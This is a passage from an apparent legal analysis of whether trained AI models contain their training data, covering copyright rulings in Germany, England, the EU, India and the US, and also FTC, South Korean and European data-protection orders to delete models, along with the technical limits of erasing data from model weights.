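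Getty accepted that the model's weights stored no copies of the photographs but argued that this did not matter. The judge therefore did not need to examine whether anyone could extract a particular photograph. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

### How far the German and English courts disagree

The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter, describes the *Suno* ruling as directly contradicting *Getty*. The two courts do describe models very differently, but the outcomes differ mostly because of what the claimants argued and proved.

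If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion reproduced one of its photographs when given only the caption, the judge, Joanna Smith, would have had to ask under her own test whether the model contained that photograph. The Munich court would have had little basis for finding that OpenAI's model had memorised the lyrics if GEMA had proved only that OpenAI trained on them, without showing any matching output.

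The works probably differed too, since famous lyrics have far more copies online than a typical stock photograph. Researchers have extracted a few training images from Stable Diffusion, including the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, so *Getty* does not show that the model contains none.

English law is closer to the Munich result than it looks. UK copyright law defines copying as reproduction "in any material form", including electronic storage in any medium, and that definition doesn't obviously rule out the same result. No English court has decided whether a work is stored in a file if the only way to get it out is to have a model generate it.

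Andrés Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, rejects the Munich view of models more generally. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026), he writes that training produces an entirely different product, which "does not contain any copies as such". He compares this to someone reading a book in one country and reciting or summarising it in another.

The comparison supports his main point, that courts should assess training and output separately because they may happen in different countries under different laws. It is weaker on storage, because copyright law does not treat a person's memory as a copy, whereas a model is a file that a company can duplicate, sell and put on a server in Germany. Guadamuz also worries that courts will treat every statistical pattern in the weights as a copy merely because the developer copied works to train the model.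 The Munich approach largely avoids this by requiring proof for each song.

### The Advocate General's opinion and the Delhi ruling

The EU Court of Justice could decide the question for Germany, though its rulings no longer bind British courts. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, is poorly suited to settling it. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, had reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article, and Gemini added details not in it, including the dimensions of a pool. Like Company claims the right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles.

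Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training, according to the Court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an online use of a press publication.

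In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses training in case it helps the Court, but cautions that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. This caution applies to his discussion of "The trained model in itself", which he separates from the copying before and during training. Both topics come under a heading which states that training involves acts of reproduction. The heading does not by itself imply that the finished model is a copy, because developers indisputably copy works when they assemble training data.

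Szpunar's view of the text and data mining exception is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar considers training on protected works generally permitted. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, developers must still respect machine-readable opt-outs and must not use obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection. Suno circumvented YouTube's download protection, so it would fail the lawful access test on Szpunar's view too.

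One can accept Szpunar's general rule and still agree with the Munich court about memorised songs. The directive lets people keep copies made for mining only as long as the mining requires, and a song that remains in a commercial model for years is not used for any further analysis. But Szpunar's rule is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that unavoidable memorisation puts training on protected works outside the exception altogether.

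The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for their judgment. If they follow Szpunar's recommendation, they will not address training, and German courts will have to decide that question themselves or refer a more suitable case.

Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court gave India's first decision on AI training in 2026, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. When the case began in 2024, he identified separate questions about storing ANI's material for training and using it to answer users. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the result a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. Its title points to the distinction between what a model has memorised and what a chatbot fetches from elsewhere. The same distinction makes *Like Company* a poor test of the German rulings.

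### The position in the United States

More than a hundred American lawsuits accuse AI companies of copyright infringement, but as of mid-2026 no American court had decided whether a model is a copy of works it has memorised, according to Lemley and Cooper. Some early claimants argued that a model is automatically an unauthorised adaptation, or "derivative work", of everything in its training data. Courts generally rejected this claim, which is much broader than GEMA's because it does not depend on whether the model retained anything from a given work.

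The narrower claim has survived at least one early challenge. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco allowed a group of artists to pursue their case that Stable Diffusion contains their works. He said the case could proceed at that stage even if the works exist in the model as mathematical representations. He had to assume that the artists' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the model is a copy.

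Cooper and Grimmelmann read the statute to mean that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. They also reject the comparison with a video recorder. A recorder copies whatever its owner feeds into it, whereas a model is better at generating some works than others because of how its developer trained it. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it refused to treat Suno as the maker of a mere recording device.

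The US Copyright Office took much the same view in its May 2025 pre-publication report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*. The Office reasoned that if a model generates a near-copy of a training example that was not in the prompt, the expression must exist in some form in the weights. It saw a strong argument that anyone who copies those weights also reproduces the memorised work, though its report does not bind courts.

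Lemley and Cooper predict a different result. They find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful and expect judges to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he previously represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in cases of this kind. The test would help such companies with most works but not the most famous ones.

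*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* would probably count as a copy inside Llama 3.1 70B, because researchers needed so little prompting to extract it. A passage that the model completes once in a thousand attempts probably would not. Suno's songs fall in between. Having to generate dozens of tracks to get "Daddy Cool" is hardly straightforward, so an American court might decide differently from the Munich court on the same evidence.

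The test also leaves open for whom extraction must be straightforward. Researchers extracted almost all of *Harry Potter* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after getting around its safeguards. If courts consider what an ordinary customer can extract, a developer could change the legal status of the weights by adding a filter. The filter is irrelevant if courts consider what someone with the file can extract. In either case, an unaltered file could become a copy when researchers publish a better extraction method.

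Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading avoids this, because on their definition the model has memorised the work whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. But nobody can then be sure which works a model contains. Under the functional test, courts have something they can measure, and developers are not liable for traces that no user will ever see.

A court that found a model to be a copy would still have to decide whether fair use applied. The two California rulings that favoured developers in 2025 are of limited help here, because neither involved models that gave users infringing copies of the claimants' books. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

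### What a court could order

A model that contains six songs also contains much that no claimant owns, and nobody can remove the songs like a chapter from a book. Courts must therefore choose between orders that leave the weights in place and orders that affect everything in them.

The Munich order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models, and separately from reproducing them in the chatbot's output. It does not require OpenAI to destroy anything. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. GEMA could enforce either prohibition before the appeal is over by posting security of €200,000.

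An output filter would deal with the second prohibition but not the first, because the lyrics would still be in the model. To comply with the first, OpenAI could buy a licence, retrain the model without the lyrics or try to remove them from the existing weights. Pajović, a lawyer who wrote about the ruling, notes that removing specific data from a trained model is difficult.

Hogan Lovells describes the order as covering infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI could also move the model to a server in another country. German users could then still use the same weights, as long as the chatbot did not give them the lyrics. This makes the ruling less drastic in practice than calling the model illegal suggests. OpenAI had in any case removed GPT-4 from the German service in April 2025, several months before the judgment.

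Suno must stop reproducing the six works, disclose how much it used them and what it earned, and pay damages. It is not yet clear whether the order covers model versions after v3.5 and v4. Complete Music Update argues that, in practice, Suno must now stop using GEMA's entire repertoire unless it gets a licence. The order does not go that far, but GEMA, which represents around 95,000 members in Germany alone, could bring the same case over any other song it can get the model to reproduce. The prospect of repeated lawsuits may give a developer a stronger reason to buy a licence than the order about six songs does.

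Under German law, a rightsholder can demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies in its possession, unless this would be disproportionate, and courts must consider the interests of third parties. The statute also exempts parts of a copy that are lawful and can be separated from the rest. That exemption would protect most of a printed anthology with one pirated poem, but it offers little protection to a model, because its lawful and unlawful contents share the same weights. Whether a model must be destroyed would therefore depend on proportionality.

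American courts have wider powers, because federal law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies and also of "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles used to reproduce them. The *New York Times*, which wants OpenAI's models destroyed, might therefore not need to prove that the models are copies. It could argue that they are articles that can be used to make copies, like printing plates. But the judge has discretion, and might refuse to order destruction because a language model, unlike a plate made to print one work, has many other uses.

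For a large general-purpose model, these considerations weigh heavily against destruction. Damages or a licence fee can compensate the owners of a few songs, whereas destroying the model would harm customers who never used it to get lyrics. Destruction would be easier to justify if the developer had ignored an injunction, or if the model were small and trained mainly on one songwriter's catalogue, because such a model would have few lawful uses and cost little to replace.

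In its 2025 settlement with authors in *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not the models it had trained.

An order to destroy a model achieves least when the model is open-weight. A court can order the developer to delete its own files and stop distributing them, but the songwriter would have to take separate action against everyone who has already downloaded the weights, in whatever country they live.

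## Unlawful training and orders to delete a model

GEMA had to show that particular songs were in a model before the Munich court would act. Data protection and consumer authorities don't always have to show what a model contains, because they have two grounds for making a company delete one. The first is that the weights hold personal data the company has no right to keep. The second is that the company broke the law when it made the model and should not keep the result, whatever the weights hold.

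Suppose a lender steals a million bank statements and uses them to fit a five-number formula that predicts who will miss a payment. Nobody could recover a customer's statement from those numbers, so on the first ground there is nothing in the formula to erase. On the second ground the formula must be deleted, because the lender made it with stolen data.

The two grounds also require different evidence. Regulators can establish that a model contains its training data through extraction tests, or through the developer's failure to show that the model is anonymous. To establish that the training was unlawful, they need only records of what the company trained on. The EDPB's guidance relies mainly on the first ground, while American and South Korean regulators have relied on the second.

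### What a European authority can order

The Irish authority asked the EDPB, among other questions about AI models, what happens if a developer trains a model unlawfully and someone then uses it. The last part of Opinion 28/2024 answers this, but only for training that processes personal data without a legal basis. It does not analyse other ways developers can break the GDPR during training, such as not telling people about the training.

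An authority that finds an infringement has a range of corrective measures. The EDPB's examples run from mild to severe:

- a fine;
- a temporary limit on the processing;
- erasure of the part of the dataset that the developer processed unlawfully;
- where that is not possible, erasure of the whole dataset, the model itself, or both.

The measure must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. Authorities may weigh the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider other ways the developer could remedy the infringement, such as retraining the model.

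The third measure on the list, erasing records from a dataset, has no effect on weights that a developer has already trained on them. It keeps the records out of the next model, but the current one still holds whatever it memorised. To remove that too, the authority has to order retraining, some other change to the weights, or erasure of the model. Erasing the whole dataset but keeping the model could be counterproductive, because the developer would need the lawful part of the data to retrain and the unlawful part to test whether the model still reproduces it.

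Feasibility will often decide whether an order is justified. For example, if a recruitment firm trained a small model on 20,000 CVs and had no right to use 500 of them, it could remove those 500 and retrain in an afternoon, so an order to do so is easy to justify. For a large language model, the same step could cost many millions of euros, and the developer will say that this is disproportionate. This factor therefore gives the most protection to the companies with the most expensive models, although they have usually processed the most personal data.

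The other factors can outweigh the cost. If a model gave out patients' medical records, an authority would struggle to defend a fine alone, because the records would remain in the weights. A fine and a filter may well be enough if the weights hold a few thousand office email addresses that are also on public websites. Fines for breaching the GDPR's basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

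National law may add to these powers. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bans the use of personal data processed in breach of data protection rules, but does not say whether the ban covers models trained on such data.

### When the developer runs its own model

The EDPB then works through three scenarios. In the first, a developer trains a model without a legal basis, personal data stays in the weights, and the same developer deploys the model. If an authority orders the developer to delete the unlawfully processed data, the developer can no longer use that data in the deployed model either. This is the most direct way for an erasure order to apply to the weights, and it applies only if the weights hold personal data.

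Without such an order, the effect of the earlier breach is less certain. Authorities have to examine whether training and deployment serve separate purposes, which would make them separate processing activities, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the lawfulness of deployment. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for deployment, the unlawful training counts against the developer when the authority weighs that interest against people's rights, partly because people may not expect anyone to use a model built this way. In theory, the developer could still deploy the model lawfully.

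### When another company uses the model

In the second scenario, personal data again stays in the weights, but a different controller deploys the model. This scenario affects far more companies, because most companies that use a language model did not train it. Each company is responsible for its own processing. Hamburg had argued that a breach in training does not make later use unlawful, but the EDPB expects the deploying company to have checked for one.

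The check should cover where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It should be more thorough if using the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data.

A small firm can't do much about the first of these points, because developers rarely publish their training data. An official finding is much easier to look up, but a court can annul it. In November 2024 the Italian authority found that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training the models behind ChatGPT, a finding that a European company building on those models could hardly ignore. A Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it.

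A supplier's declaration of compliance helps the deploying company only a little. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that the system complies with EU data protection law, but the EDPB says authorities may take this into account and need not treat it as conclusive. Filters or access restrictions can help more if the developer built them in and the deploying company cannot get around them. They count in that company's favour when it relies on legitimate interest. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines usually has no such restrictions to rely on.

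If a developer has to erase personal data, the GDPR may also require it to notify the companies that received the model. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can replace it there, but one that has published the weights may not know who has them.

### When the model is anonymous before anyone uses it

In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes sure it is anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the developer can demonstrate this, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect its use. The GDPR still applies to personal data that a company collects from users while running the model, but the earlier breach does not make that processing unlawful.

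Authorities keep their powers over the training itself. The EDPB refers back to the full range of corrective measures, including erasing the model, but does not explain which power would let an authority order the erasure of an anonymous model. Article 58 of the GDPR lets authorities order the erasure of personal data, restrict or ban processing, and make controllers bring their processing into line with the regulation. An anonymous model contains no personal data, and running it does not in itself process any. A developer could therefore argue strongly that the authority can fine the developer and have the dataset erased, but cannot act against the model.

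This seems to reward a developer that breaks the law and cleans up afterwards, since it keeps a model that it could not lawfully have made in that way. One defence is that data protection law exists to protect the people in the data. If nobody can recover anything about them, destroying the model gains them little, and a large enough fine can remove the developer's profit. But a wealthy company may regard the fine as the price of the technology. American regulators faced the same problem and reached the opposite conclusion.

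### American orders to destroy models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Since 2019 it has required several companies to destroy models along with the data used to build them. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, after disgorgement, the remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their profits. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the case against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled voters for political campaigns.

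Cambridge Analytica worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher who ran a personality survey through a Facebook app. Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. Commissioner Phillips recounts in *Opinion of the Commission* that the app then promised them it would not download their names or any other identifiable information, but collected their Facebook user IDs anyway. The app gathered profile data on about 250,000 to 270,000 users and on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan trained an algorithm on the participants' survey answers and "likes", and used it to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the survey.

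The FTC found that the promise was deceptive. In November 2019 its *Final Order* gave the company ten days to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated even partly from it. The order also permanently barred the company from benefiting from such information. Phillips relies on the FTC's general authority to make its orders broad enough to prevent similar conduct. When he explains the remedy, he does not suggest that the algorithm contained anyone's Facebook data.

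Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, although Mintz describes this order as a settlement. Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled separately and also had to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept photos after users deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had also used faces from the photos to develop face recognition technology for business customers.

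The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* treats three kinds of material separately. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete *face embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program derives from a picture of someone's face. It also had 90 days to delete any "Affected Work Product", defined as models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with users' biometric information.

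This order comes closest to addressing what a file of numbers contains. The FTC classed face embeddings as information about an individual consumer, so it accepted that a list of numbers can be about someone. This does not contradict Hamburg's view of token embeddings, because each face embedding describes one person. The FTC defined models separately, by how the company had made them.

Everalbum could keep a face embedding if the user gave express consent within the 90 days, but the order contains no such exception for models. Even if every user had consented afterwards, Everalbum would still have had to delete the models. That makes sense if the purpose is to take away what the company gained from its conduct, but not if it is to remove data that people object to.

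According to the JOLT Digest, Commissioner Rohit Chopra at the time called the deletion requirement an "important course correction" after earlier settlements. Google had paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook had paid $5 billion over its privacy controls, but neither had to give up algorithms developed with the data.

The next case, in 2022, was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over their weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected children's names, birth dates, weight and food intake without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. Hundreds of users had signed up claiming to be over 13 and later changed their birth dates to show that they were younger, but kept their access.

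The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data unless parents later agreed to let them keep it. They also had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with the children's information. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the definition of what had to be destroyed. As with Everalbum, the definition depends on whether the data was used in development, so the FTC did not have to establish what the models contained.

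The case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, differs because the main complaint was about how the company used face recognition in its shops. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, enforced standards for image quality or trained its staff properly. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to address the risk that the system would harm some customers more than others because of their race or gender.

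Under the December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for five years. The FTC also required it to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. This deletion requirement too depends on where the algorithms came from. Because the FTC objected to the use of the system, the ban probably protected customers more than the deletion did. But the deletion made it harder for Rite Aid or a supplier to switch the same system back on.

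The FTC has included similar terms in other settlements, among them its 2023 cases against Amazon's doorbell-camera company Ring and the education platform Edmodo.

### How far the American approach could reach

None of these four companies fought the deletion terms to a judgment. Cambridge Analytica defaulted and the other three settled. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. These cases therefore show what companies have accepted, but they are weak evidence of what the FTC could impose on a developer that has billions of dollars at stake and is willing to litigate.

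The wording would also be hard to apply to a large language model. A model "developed in whole or in part" with unlawfully obtained data could include one trained on trillions of tokens, of which only one post by a child was unlawfully obtained. The definition sets no minimum share and doesn't require that the data affected the result. This hardly mattered for Everalbum, because users' photos were an important source for its face recognition. But a developer that trains on a large part of the public web has almost certainly collected something it should not have, so applying the definition literally would put nearly every such model at risk.

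It is also unclear how far a deletion order extends to models derived from the offending one. If a company fine-tunes that model, or trains a new one on its output, it has arguably developed the second model "in part" with the same data. The phrase would then cover all models derived from the first, including some that belong to customers who knew nothing of the original breach. The EDPB's proportionality factors give an authority reasons to limit how far an order extends. The FTC can negotiate a similar limit, but the definitions it has used do not require one.

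### Clarifai and the limits of an order against someone else

The FTC has recently become less willing to demand deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a face recognition company that OkCupid's founders had invested in. Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos by email. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer, and the site did not tell users or let them opt out.

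The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, on 30 March 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the settlement bars the two companies for 20 years from misrepresenting how they handle data. They paid no penalty, because the FTC cannot impose fines for this type of violation. The FTC settled with the companies that had given the user photos away, and did not accuse Clarifai, which had the models, of wrongdoing.

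Clarifai deleted the models anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), it certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not say how many models there had been or how long it had used them, but it received the photos in 2014, so it may have used some for years.

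On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that people see deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". He added, in remarks reported in Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, that all options were still available but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". That test is reasonable, and it arguably favoured deletion in the OkCupid case, because Clarifai had held the photos for twelve years and OkCupid's promise to describe its practices accurately did nothing about them.

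### Alipay's scoring model in South Korea

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, dealt with a similar arrangement in January 2025, and its decision did apply to the company that had the model. Apple wanted to know whether its App Store customers in South Korea would have enough money to cover their purchases. The payment company Alipay built a model that scored each user of Kakao Pay, a Korean service, on this.

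In 2018 Kakao Pay sent Alipay its users' details three times so that Alipay could build the model. These included hashed phone numbers and email addresses, account balances and recent payments. From June 2019 to May 2024 it also sent data daily, which Alipay used to calculate scores and update the model. The transfers affected about 40 million people. Most of them had no connection with the scores, because Kakao Pay also sent Android users' data, and fewer than 20% of those who had registered it as a payment method used Apple's devices.

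The PIPC (2025) found that users had not properly consented. It fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won, and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. Its reasons for the order were that Alipay had built the model on unlawfully provided and transferred data, and that destroying it would address the root cause of the violations. The PIPC did not say that the model contained anyone's data. A model that turns balances and payment counts into a score might well hold nothing about any particular customer, like the lender's five-number formula.

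IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* says the order puts South Korea at the forefront of privacy enforcement. The Korean regulator had already applied the country's privacy law to AI training data in 2021, in a case against the chatbot company Scatter Lab.

Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it and lost in June 2026. According to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026), the Seoul Administrative Court held that users had agreed to identity checks and billing, but not to having their data sent abroad to calculate the scores. The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the company was considering an appeal. The case was about Kakao Pay's conduct, so the court did not have to review the order to destroy Alipay's model.

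### Italy's decision on OpenAI

In the best-known European action against a language model developer, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The action did not involve deleting a model. It followed a software error in March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. The Garante lifted the ban in April on nine conditions, which its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out.

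One condition was that people could have false information about them corrected in ChatGPT's output, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to make corrections, and offered forms for objecting or requesting deletion. The condition did not specify whether the data had to be erased from the model's weights or only kept out of its answers.

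In its final decision in November 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI had, among other things, not reported the data breach to it, not explained its processing clearly and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began to process the data. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

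The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. The Irish authority became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had formally opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete by then. It had sent the Irish authority its files on those it regarded as continuing. The court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision.

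The court did not decide OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about the legal basis for training. The ruling therefore does not establish that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models, and another authority could still find that it had none. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which appeared the day after the hearing, describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision, but the court's written reasons show that this is wrong.

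Under its theory, the Garante also did not have to decide what the weights contain. The Garante treated the missing legal basis as a breach that was complete before February 2024, which fits a failure to prepare properly before training. If it had accused OpenAI of unlawfully storing personal data in the weights, the breach would have continued for as long as OpenAI kept the model. On the Garante's own reasoning, Ireland would then have had jurisdiction over that part of the case.

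### Other European cases

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large American technology companies, went to the High Court in Dublin over the use of European users' public posts on the social network X to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended on 4 September, when X made that undertaking permanent. The Commission did not announce any order to destroy a version of Grok trained on the posts.

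The Irish authority sent its questions about AI models to the EDPB that same day. The settlement had left open what should happen to a model that a company had already trained, and the EDPB's three scenarios come closest to answering this. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training. In March 2026 Cross-Border Data Forum still counted the Italian decision as the only final GDPR action of its kind, which suggests that the inquiry had not produced a decision by then.

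Regulators also avoided confronting Meta over its training on Facebook and Instagram posts. Four days after the Cologne court rejected the application to stop it, the Hamburg authority decided not to open urgent proceedings. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order*, the other German authorities agreed. They thought an emergency measure in one country was a poor way to settle disagreements across Europe, particularly as EU regulators were planning to evaluate Meta's approach together.

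In early 2025 the Garante limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). This did not affect DeepSeek's published weights, which anyone in Italy could still download and run.

European authorities have issued their broadest deletion orders against Clearview AI, an American company that collects face photos from the web and lets customers, mainly police forces, search them. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million and told it to delete the data of people in their countries. The French authority fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it had complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, and the orders have been hard to enforce.

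These orders did not raise the question of what a trained model contains. Clearview keeps a searchable database of photos and face embeddings. Each one belongs to a single person, and Clearview can delete it without deleting the others. The neural network that turns a photo into an embedding is a separate file, and the European authorities did not order Clearview to destroy it. The FTC, by contrast, required Everalbum to delete both the embeddings and the models.

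### What authorities have decided and destroyed

In five of the cases described here, four from the FTC and one from South Korea, an authority ordered a company to destroy models. None of these orders depended on a finding that the models held personal data, and none of the European actions produced a binding decision on that question. The Danish authority, Hamburg and the EDPB have addressed it, but in guidance, a discussion paper and opinions, none of which required a company to delete anything.

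No regulator is known to have made a company destroy a large general-purpose model. The models in the five orders predicted personalities, recognised faces, supported a children's weight-loss app or estimated whether someone could pay. Their owners could replace them or do without them, and relatively few outsiders depended on them. The actions against the developers of ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek led, respectively, to a fine that was later annulled, an undertaking and a restriction on user data.

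The five orders therefore do not prove that a regulator could make OpenAI or Google delete a flagship model. They do show that an authority can have a model destroyed without proving what is in it. Whether a model contains its training data still matters for a European authority, because the authority's clearest power is to order the erasure of personal data.

Even for a small model, outsiders have trouble confirming that a company has complied. The FTC required Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and WW to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury. The FTC can interview staff and inspect records, but it can't inspect copies it doesn't know about. Years before the FTC's order, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data from the survey app. The FTC later found that other people or companies still had it.

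## What it takes to erase data from weights

Alipay could comply with the South Korean order by destroying its whole scoring model. A person's request to erase a single fact about themselves from a chatbot is much smaller but technically harder, because the weights that produce that fact are also used for everything else the model does.

In an invented example, Anna Lindqvist is an accountant in Malmö. When users ask a chatbot about her, it often answers that a court convicted her of tax fraud, which is false, and that she once had treatment for alcohol addiction, which is true. A former partner posted about the treatment on a forum, and other websites copied the post. Lindqvist asks the developer to erase both statements.

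### What the developer would have to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a controller to erase a person's data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies, such as unlawful processing or an objection that the controller has no overriding reason to reject. Controllers normally have a month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. Anna's case looks strong on both statements because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives health data extra protection.

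The developer first has to find out where each statement comes from. The forum post exists in many copies, so the model may well have memorised the treatment. The claim about a conviction could come from a false web page, or the model could have invented it because texts that mention accountants and courts often also mention fraud. If the model invented it, there is no training document to delete, and the weights may hold nothing specific to Anna about a conviction.

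The GDPR does not define erasure, and the EDPB's opinion on AI models does not explain when data in weights would count as erased. One possible answer is to apply the opinion's test for anonymity to a single person. Their data would then count as erased once the chance of anyone extracting it from the model, by means reasonably likely to be used, was insignificant.

A stricter definition comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the method that is supposed to remove the answer. The method has succeeded only if

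I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the answer by studying the treated weights. To meet this definition in Anna's case, the weights would have to look no different from those of a model trained in a world where she never had treatment. The definition counts a fact as still present even if nobody yet knows how to extract it, but under the EDPB's test, such a fact might not matter.

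Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims of "unlearning." Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights. Suppression makes particular outputs less likely and may leave the weights unchanged.

### Training a new model without the data

The most thorough response is to delete every document about Anna's treatment from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. The deleted documents then cannot influence the new weights. The developer can prove this with its records of the dataset and the training run, so an inspector doesn't have to try to extract the documents from the model.

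That proof depends on the developer finding all the relevant documents. Developers rarely sort training data by person, and a search for Anna's name will miss a post about "my ex, the accountant". Wei and colleagues' models recalled personal details from many differently worded biographies, so a model could still learn Anna's details if a few dozen rewritten copies stay in the dataset. The developer also has to decide what to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a person's request to remove their pictures from an image generator's training data covers family photos or photos with the person in the background.

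Retraining is less reliable for removing the false conviction. If the old model invented it, the new one may do the same. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that a model can generate a phone number even after every document containing it has been deleted, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same data can answer the same question differently. If the new model doesn't mention a conviction, the developer can't be sure the deletion is why.

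No developer will retrain a large language model within a month because one person asked. A developer could collect requests and handle them together. Developers regularly replace their main models, so leaving the data out of the next one takes little work beyond finding it. Anna's data would remain in the current model until the developer withdrew that model. Retraining does little deliberate damage, but the developer loses the work it did on the old model after initial training and has to repeat its tests.

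### Retraining one part of a model

A developer can prepare for erasure requests by dividing the training data into separate portions, called shards, training a smaller model on each, and combining the models' answers. When someone asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained that person's data. Researchers call this exact unlearning because it gives the same guarantee as retraining from scratch without the data. Bogen and colleagues avoid the term because it suggests that a developer can exactly remove anything, including patterns that no single document contains.

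The savings depend on how widely the data are spread. If a person appears in k documents, distributed at random among S equal shards, the developer has to retrain on average

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

of the models. With 20 shards, someone mentioned in one document costs 5% of a full retraining. Someone mentioned in ten documents affects about eight shards, or 40%. A batch of 50 requests about one document each affects 18 or 19 of the 20, which is barely cheaper than starting again.

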